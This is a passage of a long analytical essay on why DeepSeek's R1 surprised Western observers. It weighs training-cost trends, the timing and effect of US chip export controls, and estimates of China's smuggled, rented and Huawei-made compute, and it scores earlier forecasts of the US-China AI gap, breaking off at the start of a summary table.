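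- Liang Wenfeng had said that gaps in training methods and in the use of data each cost a factor of two, so that DeepSeek needed four times the computing power for the same results.
- American companies keep some of their best models private, which makes the public gap look smaller than the real one.
- DeepSeek, whose preview results were already public, had in their view timed the full release for Trump's inauguration to shake confidence in American leadership.

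Heim and Huang offered no direct evidence for the last point. Like Amodei, they also wanted tighter export controls, and a finding that DeepSeek had done nothing extraordinary suits that position. But one of their arguments is sound whatever their motives. DeepSeek trained its model on H800s, whose export the second rule has since stopped, so the model is little evidence of how the later rules will work.

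People who called the reaction excessive disagreed about why. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, collected the views of the council's specialists in *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* (2025). One of them, Rush Doshi, described "downplayers" who believed that DeepSeek had relied on a secret supply of advanced chips. Amodei took the reported training cost at face value and said it was normal. These positions conflict because, if DeepSeek understated its costs, V3 was a smaller advance than the trend predicted.

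A normal cost also doesn't prove that the market was wrong. Michael Horowitz, another of the council's specialists, said that the advantage of being first might be limited for this generation of models. Sam Winter-Levy at Carnegie thought investors had learned that the American giants' position was less secure than they had assumed. An investor who had bought shares at a price that assumed a lasting American monopoly had a reason to sell, even if V3's cost didn't surprise engineers.

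Amodei had a better case against the fall in Nvidia's shares, which he called "baffling". He wrote that companies had always used efficiency gains to build better models, so cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips. The cost trend alone does not show this. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* explains that the effect on demand depends on whether buyers shift spending towards AI as it gets cheaper. But Amodei's expectation looked right by April 2026, when American companies were building data centres on a scale that Epoch AI compared to the Manhattan Project and Apollo at their peaks.

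### Who had expected a Chinese company

A cost trend can help predict roughly when somebody will build a cheaper model, but not where. Amodei acknowledged that the first company to demonstrate the expected saving was Chinese, which he said had "never happened before" and was geopolitically significant. Lin and Heim conceded that America's advantage in algorithms had "weakened for now". Both statements are hard to reconcile with the view that nothing unusual had happened.

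Few people had predicted it. The summary of the 2023 paper by Pilz and colleagues refers to "actors" and names no country. The newsletter ChinaTalk called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" in *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China’s AI Race*, but only on 27 November 2024, a week after the preview. On 2 December, Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face and posts there as clem (2024), predicted that China would "start to lead the AI race" in 2025. His prediction came before V3, but it went further than what R1 later showed. Even in China, AI specialists rarely discussed DeepSeek before December 2024, according to *DeepSeek the View from China* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

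Amodei's own record is mixed. On 6 January 2025, eleven days after V3 came out, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in the Wall Street Journal (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They wrote that export controls "appear to have been effective" and warned that China was working around them to catch up, but did not mention V3 or the possibility of a cheap Chinese model. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had "certainly" taken notice of V3 when it appeared, which may well be true.

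### Whether the easy catch-up ended

Amodei also predicted that the crossover would end "rapidly", as companies raised their spending on reasoning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Patel and colleagues likewise expected that matching a new capability would take longer in the future. Matt Sheehan at Carnegie was more cautious and proposed watching whether DeepSeek could match o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model.

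Amodei was wrong at least about the timing, because fifteen months later the gap had not clearly widened. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Chinese models had not fallen far behind on an index that combines many benchmarks, and that the capability gap had changed little. TechInsights (2026), a semiconductor research firm, put DeepSeek's V4 in the same class as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

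One reason may be that the difference in computing power did not grow as he had expected. Epoch AI guessed, without much confidence, that it had stayed about the same overall, but thought this could change soon as the new American data centres opened and export controls held Chinese companies back. Tang Jie, head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had said that the gap might be widening.

Distillation is another likely reason. Epoch AI estimated that it can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Anthropic had by then accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. A follower that can distill the leader's models does not have to pay for all the same development, so the leader's rising budget protects its lead less than Amodei's argument implies. In his January essay, Amodei had left distillation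 out and taken DeepSeek at its word about how it had trained its models.

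## The view that analysts put too much weight on chips

Before R1, many people judged China's prospects in AI by its supply of chips. They expected Chinese models to stay well behind because training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips and American rules limited which ones China could buy. A third explanation of the surprise is that this reasoning misled everyone who relied on it.

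Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after the market fell, argues that "scarcity fosters innovation". It says American companies had assumed more computing power was always better, and that a company with plenty of chips feels little pressure to use them well. Chinese engineers could not keep adding the best chips, so they looked for ways to train good models with fewer. The commentary also names two older weaknesses in the controls: restricted chips are sold on a black market, and Chinese companies can easily use chips in other countries without owning them.

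Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University made a similar argument in an interview with the news agency AFP for the Bangkok Post's *DeepSeek's 'Sputnik moment' exposes holes in US chip curbs*. He said the chip shortage had forced DeepSeek to train more efficient models, and concluded that export controls are "ineffective at preventing other countries from developing frontier models".

This view combines two separate complaints. One is that analysts miscounted, and Chinese companies had far more good chips than Washington thought. If so, a correct count might still have predicted R1. The other is that DeepSeek came close to American models with very few chips, so a better count would not have helped. Evidence of smuggling suggests a miscount, but it also weakens the claim about efficiency, because a company that can buy smuggled chips has less need to economise.

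### Scarcity and efficiency

DeepSeek's engineering does show the influence of the export rules. Many of V3's improvements compensate for the H800's slow connections. DeepSeek's engineers even wrote some instructions in PTX, a language one level below CUDA, which most people use to program Nvidia's chips. American companies with H100s had less reason to do such work, which CSIS describes as extremely difficult and, until then, rarely attempted.

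Research elsewhere in China moved in a similar direction. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that after the October 2022 rule Chinese researchers put relatively more emphasis on shrinking models, adapting them cheaply and running them with less hardware. This is only an association, and ChatGPT, released less than two months after the rule, changed research priorities everywhere. Most of these methods also apply to models that have already been trained, whereas the claim about V3 is that scarcity made training cheaper. In written testimony to a House committee in 2026, Kyle Chan attributed China's interest in efficiency to scarce capital and Beijing's priorities as well as to scarce computing power.

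CSIS rejected the claim that the controls had spurred innovation. Every leading AI company already had a strong financial motive to be efficient, and High-Flyer had been obsessed with efficiency before any chip controls existed. DeepSeek's results should also be compared with what it would have done with unlimited chips, and CSIS thought China might already have been ahead without the controls. It also said that Nvidia was selling every chip it could get made, so a chip withheld from China went to another customer, usually an American one. That last point supports keeping the controls, but it doesn't show whether a shortage of chips makes companies more efficient.

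Training costs were already falling, so the chip shortage can explain at most the difference between V3's cost and the trend. Even on assumptions unfavourable to Amodei, V3 was less than three times cheaper to train than the trend implied. DeepSeek is also an odd example of scarcity, since its parent had been one of China's largest owners of A100s. If shortage were the main cause, the efficient model should have come from one of the many Chinese laboratories that had fewer chips.

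Liang Wenfeng saw the chip shortage as a hindrance. In July 2024, six months before R1, he said that money had "never been the problem" and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company had to temporarily stop accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it far more likely that DeepSeek had too few chips to serve everyone. CSIS also interprets Liang's remark about needing up to four times the computing power as describing the disadvantage of using H800s, but according to Heim and Huang, he was not talking about chips.

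The controls probably affected which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but there is little evidence that they made Chinese AI more efficient overall than it would otherwise have been.

### How analysts count China's chips

The other complaint is that analysts miscounted the chips. No government publishes a total, so analysts estimate how many chips Chinese companies get through each route and add up the results. They convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. An A100 counts as about 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. The conversion suits training better than inference (running a finished model for its users). The H20 may be better than an H100 at inference because it has very fast memory.

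ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* applies this method to chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designers, mainly Huawei | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
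| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Lawful purchases are the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia and its American rival AMD publish accounts. Nvidia reported more than $9 billion of sales to China between the end of October 2022 and the end of October 2023, according to CSIS. Such figures can mislead, because they include chips that AI developers rarely use and because a customer's billing address may not be where the chips are shipped. In one financial year, Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but 2% by shipping address.

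ChinaTalk, drawing on Epoch AI's data, estimated Nvidia's sales under each version of the rules:

- Up to October 2022, China bought about 198,000 A100s, worth 62,000 H100-equivalents.
- In the following year it bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, worth 155,000 together.
- From then until April 2025 it bought about 1.5 million H20s, worth 224,000.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, less than 2% of the H800s that China had lawfully bought. No one needed to assume a secret supply to conclude that a Chinese company could train such a model.

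Estimates of smuggled chips are much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 by almost a third, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents, because of one court case, in which American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro over a scheme involving $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

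Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling to China from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The total smuggled depends on what share of smuggling is detected. If all the allegations were true, the total would range from 375,000 if they covered 80% of the trade to 3 million if they covered 10%. Epoch AI used 25% as its central guess, partly because of what is known about detecting tax evasion and corporate fraud. After deducting for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, it estimated about 530,000.

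On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, using journalists' interviews with sellers. After allowing for buyers who bypass dealers, it arrived at about 700,000 chips. Combining the two methods gave 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggling would have supplied most of the AI computing power inside China.

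Epoch AI's figure is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, but the gap in the number of chips is smaller because Epoch AI assumed that more of the 2025 chips were B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Customs records support the idea of a large trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a September 2026 analysis in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

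Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, when Nvidia lawfully delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Huawei's shipments rose to about 812,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. IDC also counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China that year, which is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's figure of 1.5 million H20s for the whole period up to April 2025. Shipment counts are a poor measure of computing power because they treat weak and powerful cards alike.

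Huawei's output also overstates what Chinese factories can do. Government officials told CSIS that Taiwan's TSMC had made more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that hold a chip's circuits, for Huawei's 910B on orders from shell companies acting for Huawei. Huawei's stronger chip, the 910C, uses two of these dies. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which together contain 1.9 million dies. Even if a quarter of the 910Cs fail during assembly, as industry sources told CSIS, the Taiwanese dies could have supplied most of Huawei's chips. The American government tried to cut off this supply in January 2025. At China's SMIC, only about 16 of the roughly 80 dies on each wafer work perfectly.

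Rented chips are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's table. The estimate depends heavily on one data centre in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies how much of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents worldwide are available for anyone to rent, but this is only an upper limit on what Chinese firms could be renting. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. That seems mistaken, since during training the chips mostly exchange data with one another, and they can all be in the same building. Chinese limits on sending data abroad are a likelier obstacle.

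In a second article under the same title, ChinaTalk worked backwards from the computing power that China's AI services and training runs would need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment, and changing that figure by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000.

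### The totals for both countries

At the end of 2025, the world's leading AI chips amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes more than 70% of this to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google alone has about 5 million. Chinese companies own just over 5%, roughly a million, and their share has been falling.

That percentage is well below ChinaTalk's estimate of about 14% of the world's supply, with a range from 9% to 24%. However, Epoch AI left out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers. ChinaTalk's figures for lawful purchases and Huawei's chips alone add up to 1.16 million, or just under 6%. The two counts are therefore close for the categories both include, and most of the difference comes from smuggled and rented chips.

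More recent estimates also put the United States well ahead in computing power. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a Hoover Institution article in Freedom Frequency, put American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's in November 2026. The gap in new production is larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projected that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated from satellite images that Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

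These totals are of limited use for predicting the next Chinese model, because a single training run like V3's uses a tiny part of the national stock. Total computing power matters more for how many experiments a country's laboratories can run and how many users they can serve. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about half of which went to serving users.

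### Why export controls act late

People who expected the 2022 controls to hold DeepSeek back also misjudged the timing. Nvidia builds electrical fuses into its chips so that it can disable a defective part and sell the rest. To get around the first rule, it blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their connections and sold them as A800s. The H800 needed only a minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the Biden administration understood by December 2022 that these chips would defeat the purpose of the rule. The administration did not ban them until October 2023.

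So some of the people responsible for the policy had judged the problem correctly within two months. Anyone who still believed in 2024 that Chinese laboratories had no good chips was not misled by the chip count, because they had not looked at it. They were ignoring facts that the government knew and that Nvidia's published sales clearly showed.

The new rule could stop further sales after October 2023, but China kept the chips it already had. At the reported 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 chips, training V3 would have taken 1,361 hours, or about 57 days. The run could therefore have started as late as the end of October 2024 and still finished before V3's release in late December.

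| Date | Event | Consequence for V3 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First rule stops the A100 and H100 | Nvidia prepares substitutes |
| By March 2023 | Nvidia markets the H800 in China | Chinese companies can buy it lawfully |
| October 2023 | Second rule stops the H800 | Sales end, but existing chips keep working |
| October 2024 | Latest start for a 57-day run | Any lawfully bought H800 is already about a year old |
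| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | The run needed no chip sold after the second rule |

The dates support Heim and Huang's argument about the later rules, because V3 could have appeared on the same day even if the second rule had worked perfectly.

A ban on sales starts to hurt when a company needs more chips than it has. Suppose a laboratory owns S chips, its present training run needs n of them, and the need grows by a factor g each year. Its stock will last

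t = ln(S/n) / ln(g)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a laboratory with 10,000 H800s whose current run needs 2,048, as V3's did. CSIS cites an estimate from Epoch AI that the computing resources behind AI grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the stock lasts about one year after V3. If the need grows only threefold, it lasts about 17 months. The calculation leaves out chips needed for experiments and for users, which would shorten the time, and the possibility of running the same chips for longer, which would extend it. But it suggests that a laboratory of this size would begin to feel the October 2023 rule around the end of 2025 or in early 2026.

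Meanwhile, competitors keep buying chips. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's total AI capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, a country's share would fall to about a tenth of its original level in two years if it added no chips. Each new generation of chips also costs less to run for the same work, so relying on old ones becomes a growing disadvantage.

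Controls on the inputs to chipmaking take even longer to have an effect, partly because Chinese companies often learn of them in advance and stockpile. Plans to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked in August 2024, but the restrictions didn't take effect until December. Industry sources told CSIS that by then Huawei had stored enough for at least a year of production. Before the Netherlands restricted exports of lithography machines in 2023, SMIC had likewise bought far more of them than it could use.

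### The chips behind V4

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, thirty months after the second rule, so it should have been a much better test of the controls. If they had worked, DeepSeek would have had to train V4 on old H800s, on H20s or on Chinese chips.

The best evidence suggests that DeepSeek had better chips. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a way to identify the chip used to train a model from its published weights (the trained parameters). Before training, software fills the network with random numbers, whose pattern depends on a starting value (the seed) and the number of processor cores in the chip. Training alters these numbers but leaves traces of them, so an investigator can try trillions of combinations of seed and core count until one reproduces the traces. The method correctly identified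 the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

V3 matched Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and the H800, as DeepSeek had reported. Both versions of V4 matched the next generation, Blackwell. Moonshot's earlier models had also matched Hopper, but its Kimi K3, which caused a second surprise in July 2026, matched Blackwell. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires an American licence, and no such licence has been reported.

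The fingerprint identifies only the chips on which a training run began, though switching hardware afterwards would be odd. It also doesn't show where the chips were. DeepSeek might have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips in another country, which American rules generally allow. Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, with a range of 750 to 6,000. If each chip counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the central estimate is about 0.2% of ChinaTalk's total for China. Even strict enforcement would have trouble stopping leaks that small.

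Older chips have not become useless, however. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could read from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent all matched Hopper.

Chinese chips have so far played a smaller part. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train V4 (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model that has already learned to predict text, so this does not show that Huawei's chips could have trained V4 from the start. Feng (2026) wrote in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training. According to CSIS, DeepSeek had found by early 2025 that a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance at inference but was unattractive for training.

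### Changes in the rules since late 2025

While Chinese companies were getting hold of better chips, Washington relaxed some of its restrictions. It reopened sales of the H20 in summer 2025, but Beijing restricted imports of the chip, so the change had less effect than Nvidia had hoped. Since late 2025 the US government has moved to allow sales of the H200, a much stronger Hopper chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculated that the revised rules could cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia was still preparing its first H200 exports in April 2026. ChinaTalk left the pending orders out of its count because regulators had not settled them.

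In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that capped exports of computing power to most countries and would have affected rented chips. The Trump administration had also withdrawn that rule by July, as CNAS (2025) noted. These changes make the later evidence harder to interpret, because a Chinese company that does well in 2027 may have done so with chips that Washington chose to let it buy.

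### Whether the controls failed or had not yet taken effect

Two readings of V3 and R1 were plausible in early 2025, and they led to different expectations for 2026.

Ding argued that controls cannot stop a country from building frontier models. If that is right, Chinese developers should have kept up by making better use of the chips they had, with little need for restricted ones. CSIS argued instead that the controls would have most of their effect later, as models came to need ten or a hundred times more computing power. In that case, the gap in chips should widen first, and Chinese models should then fall further behind.

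The gap in chips widened. China's share of the world's computing power fell, and Huawei remained far behind Nvidia. But the capability lag has not clearly grown. Epoch AI had found little change by spring 2026. In November, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, close to Fist's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek's most impressive advances in 2025.

Ding was therefore right that Chinese companies would stay close, but his explanation has held up less well. If scarcity had taught DeepSeek and Moonshot to do without advanced chips, it is hard to explain why they moved to Blackwell despite the restrictions. CSIS was right that the chips mattered, but has so far been wrong about how far Chinese companies would fall behind. Its defenders can reply that V4 and K3 do not show what Chinese laboratories could do under effective controls, because both companies had chips that the controls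 cover. Distillation complicates the comparison further.

That reply is more useful for designing export rules than for estimating Chinese capabilities. A forecaster has to predict what Chinese companies will build with the chips they get, including smuggled and rented ones. CSIS itself had warned in 2025 that smuggling could defeat the policy. Chips were still useful evidence when analysts looked at which companies had them. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s pointed to DeepSeek years before R1, while national chip totals did not.

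A clearer test may come with DeepSeek's next model. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reports that Liang told investors he wanted to train more on domestic chips and expected Huawei to begin deliveries as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese press report of the plan in November. If V5 appears on time and comes close to its American contemporaries, it will be the first strong evidence that DeepSeek can do without Nvidia, though analysts would still have to find out who made the dies inside Huawei's chips.

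## What was forecast before 2025 and how it turned out

All three explanations of the surprise depend on what informed people expected before R1. If most of them thought China was years behind, Washington's critics are right that a mistaken belief needed correcting. If they expected a Chinese model within months, R1 was on trend in its timing as well as its cost. If the pessimists based their view mainly on chips, the third explanation gains support.

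A forecaster could be wrong about how far China was behind, whether the gap was growing or shrinking, or which Chinese laboratory would become prominent. In Epoch AI's data, which begin in 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The underlying scores are too imprecise for a forecasting error of two or three months to mean much, but an error of most of a year is clear.

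### Early alarm about Chinese leadership

Before ChatGPT, the usual mistake in America was probably to overrate China's AI capabilities. *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, July 2019) described a conventional wisdom that China was close to leading the world in AI. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, thought this was exaggerated.

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, warned in August 2020 that China would lead unless the United States spent billions more on research, according to *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (Vanian, 2020). Without that spending, he said, Americans would wonder "in 10 or 20 years" how they had missed it. He also wrote a report with Graham Allison of Harvard, "Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?", which the China Leadership Monitor cites as an example of overstating China's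 challenge.

Claims like these are almost impossible to score. Schmidt's is conditional and extends to 2040. According to Research Money's *China has become a global innovator*, Harvard's Belfer Center wrote in 2021 that China was already first in some technologies and would overtake the United States in others "within the next decade". But the Belfer report covered six fields, from AI to green energy, so its claim could hold even if China fell behind in AI.

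"AI" also meant something different in 2019, when the Chinese companies that impressed foreigners were mostly good at recognising faces and images. That skill is weak evidence of an ability to build language models. Ding was right to doubt the conventional wisdom about general-purpose models, since every frontier model in Epoch AI's series is American.

### The estimate of two years

After ChatGPT appeared, opinion moved the other way. Ding, Xiao and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Foreign Affairs, June 2023) that fear of China should not stop Congress from regulating AI. They wrote that China "trails years, not months" behind its competitors in large language models. Chinese researchers had told them the gap was at least two or three years.

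They gave more evidence than anyone else who used such a figure. Forbes had praised WuDao 2.0, a Chinese model, for having ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, but they had looked closely at it and found that the count was inflated because it combined the predictions of several models. Baidu had shown only recorded examples when it launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot. They had also found 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia's chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Censorship was another burden. One Chinese chief executive joked that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together recall the protests of 1989. Finally, Chinese laboratories depended on foreign research and would slow down if foreign laboratories did.

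Toner and her co-authors were right about WuDao and Ernie Bot. "Years, not months" is defensible if the gap was near its maximum of 14 months when they wrote. Their estimate of two or three years was at least ten months too high. Their own comparison with the cyclist was a reason to doubt it, since a rider has to stay close behind the leader to benefit from the slipstream.

Others arrived at similar estimates for different reasons. In October 2023, Schmidt put China "a couple years behind", according to the Harvard Gazette (2023). He blamed the chip controls and a shortage of Chinese training text, but predicted that China would eventually win. That same month, a guest on ChinaTalk expected China to lag for a while because its companies put so much effort into complying with regulations and many of their founders did not seem eager to build world-leading products. More than a year later,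 the guest reconsidered this forecast in the newsletter's comments and wrote that the culture had changed.

In April 2024 Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said that Chinese companies were "possibly two years behind" and that the chip controls had "definitely affected" them (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). On 7 May Schmidt raised his own estimate of the US lead to "two or three years probably", which he called an eternity in his world (Barinka, Hyde and Alba, 2024, *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok*).

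Taken literally, these figures are hard to believe. ChatGPT had come out only 17 months before Tsai spoke, so he and Schmidt were implying that no Chinese model had yet caught up with its first version. Public test results already suggested otherwise. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, reproduces the April 2024 scores from SuperCLUE, a broad Chinese-language test. Twelve Chinese models scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a later version of the model behind the original ChatGPT. The best two scored 73, against 75 for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 13 months earlier. A test in Chinese favours Chinese companies, but probably not by enough to hide a two-year gap. By June, Alibaba's Qwen2 had tied for second place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so Tsai may have underestimated even his own company's work.

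Schmidt's forecast also looks wrong if a two-year gap means that China would need two years to match the best American model of the day. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the month of his interview, and DeepSeek's V3 beat it less than eight months later. Patel and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that it was less impressive than it sounded.

Kai-Fu Lee, who runs the Chinese start-up 01.AI, told Fortune (2024) in May 2024, "When GPT-5 comes, we will be steps behind." GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, while a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from two weeks earlier scored 145. Lee was right that Chinese models would be behind, but he gave no number to compare with the actual gap.

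Liang Wenfeng's remark of July 2024 is more interesting than it first looks. In the interview that ChinaTalk later translated, he said that people in China often spoke of a gap of "one or two years", but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. So he was repeating a common figure and did not think it very important. It fits reasonably well with his separate estimate that Chinese laboratories needed four times the computing power for the same result. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of r each year, a laboratory whose methods are four times less efficient is behind by

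t = ln 4 / ln r

years. That comes to 12 months at Amodei's fourfold rate and 15 months at the threefold rate. At tenfold, Epoch AI's later best guess, it is seven months, the same as the measured average. The agreement may be luck, because the calculation covers only methods and leaves out the difference in the number of chips. The lower end of Liang's range was plausible and the upper end was about as wrong as Tsai.

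### Who noticed DeepSeek

SemiAnalysis published a very different assessment on the same day as Schmidt's "eternity" remark. In *OpenAI Is Doomed?*, Patel and Nishball (2024) described DeepSeek's V2, released the day before, as better than Meta's Llama 3 70B and cheaper to run. Training V2 had taken a fifth of the compute used for Llama 3 70B and about a twentieth of that used for GPT-4. Patel and Nishball called V2's technical paper probably the best of the year and concluded that "Chinese companies are now competitive as well."

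They also calculated that DeepSeek could make money on V2 even if its servers stood idle for much of the day. At V2's published prices and claimed peak speed, a server with eight H800 chips would earn $50.40 an hour, and such a server cost about $15 an hour in China. V2's low price set off a price war, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all cut their prices within weeks.

In January 2024, Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 356* (Clark, 2024) that DeepSeek's first large language model beat a Llama 2 model of similar size on most English tests but came a distant second to GPT-4 on three other tests. After DeepSeek released V2, he concluded in *Import AI 372* (Clark, 2024) that the company had hired "inscrutable wizards" who understood Nvidia's software in depth. He expected Chinese AI models to become as familiar as Chinese electric cars and drones, and thought China had many teams capable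 of real invention despite the chip restrictions.

Newspapers wrote about DeepSeek in the summer of 2024. After R1 came out, the consultant Angelo Calvello listed in Institutional Investor what investors could have read. A Bloomberg columnist had reported that DeepSeek's programming model impressed engineers around the world at a fraction of the usual cost, and the Financial Times had quoted an American AI scientist on the company's unusual design. A DeepSeek programming model also prompted *The state of open-source LLMs as of summer 2024* (2024), a long essay on a discussion forum. This coverage supports the critics' claim that the evidence was public, and it is particularly awkward for investors, since Bloomberg and the Financial Times are written for them. But these pieces praised DeepSeek for cheap models that were good at programming, and none predicted that it would come close to OpenAI's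 best model by January.

People who surveyed the whole Chinese industry tended to favour other companies. For its August 2024 report, ITIF interviewed experts, held a round table and studied two companies in detail. It named Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot and MiniMax as China's top four generative AI start-ups, and some experts considered Zhipu the front-runner. The report mentions DeepSeek in its discussion of SuperCLUE, where V2 tied for third. ITIF also cited a count of at least 262 Chinese start-ups trying to launch generative AI products, so nobody could reasonably have been expected to pick DeepSeek in 2023. The choice was much easier by July 2024, when Liang's interviewer counted only seven start-ups building large models in China, and one of them, DeepSeek, had just forced the biggest technology companies to cut their prices.

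The best estimate of the gap on record came from a forum discussion of DeepSeek's 20 November preview, under the post *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*. One commenter said DeepSeek had been the best Chinese research group for at least a year. Another defended the rule of thumb that China was "half a year to a year behind". This commenter advised people to expect a partial Chinese copy six to 12 months after an American laboratory announced something new, and to judge it against the best Western model of six to 12 months before. Epoch AI's average of seven months falls within that range. The rule overestimated the lag for reasoning models, because DeepSeek's preview came only ten weeks after o1-preview, and R1 a little over four months after it.

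### Forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms ask many people for probabilities on questions with fixed rules, so the answers are easier to score than a remark in an interview. On 7 October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) asked whether, within 12 months, a Chinese model would rank among the top three on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The question mentions Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu as examples of Chinese developers, but not DeepSeek.

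The 88 participants had a better record than the platform's average forecaster. Their combined estimate was 28% at the end of October. By about 22 November, two days after DeepSeek's preview, it had fallen to 24%, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's consensus page. The final estimate was 30%. The answer turned out to be yes, because R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025.

A single miss at 30% does not show that the crowd was foolish, but the timing makes it look somewhat worse. If a year's probability p is spread evenly, the chance of the event within d days is

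1 − (1 − p)^(d/365).

With p at 24% and the 62 days from 22 November to 23 January, this gives about 5%. It is more revealing that the estimate did not jump after DeepSeek's preview. Perhaps the forecasters had not heard of it, or had seen too many Chinese models disappoint in use.

In a smaller play-money market, *Will a Chinese AI developer announce a model rivaling o3 performance by February 2025?*, traders put the probability at 2% shortly before the deadline. That was sensible, since a Chinese company would have had only about six weeks to match the results OpenAI announced on 20 December. The figure is weak evidence of what traders expected over a longer period.

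### The record in one table

In the last column, "too high" means that the claim put China further behind than Epoch AI's series does.

| Date | Who | Claim | Evidence used | What happened |
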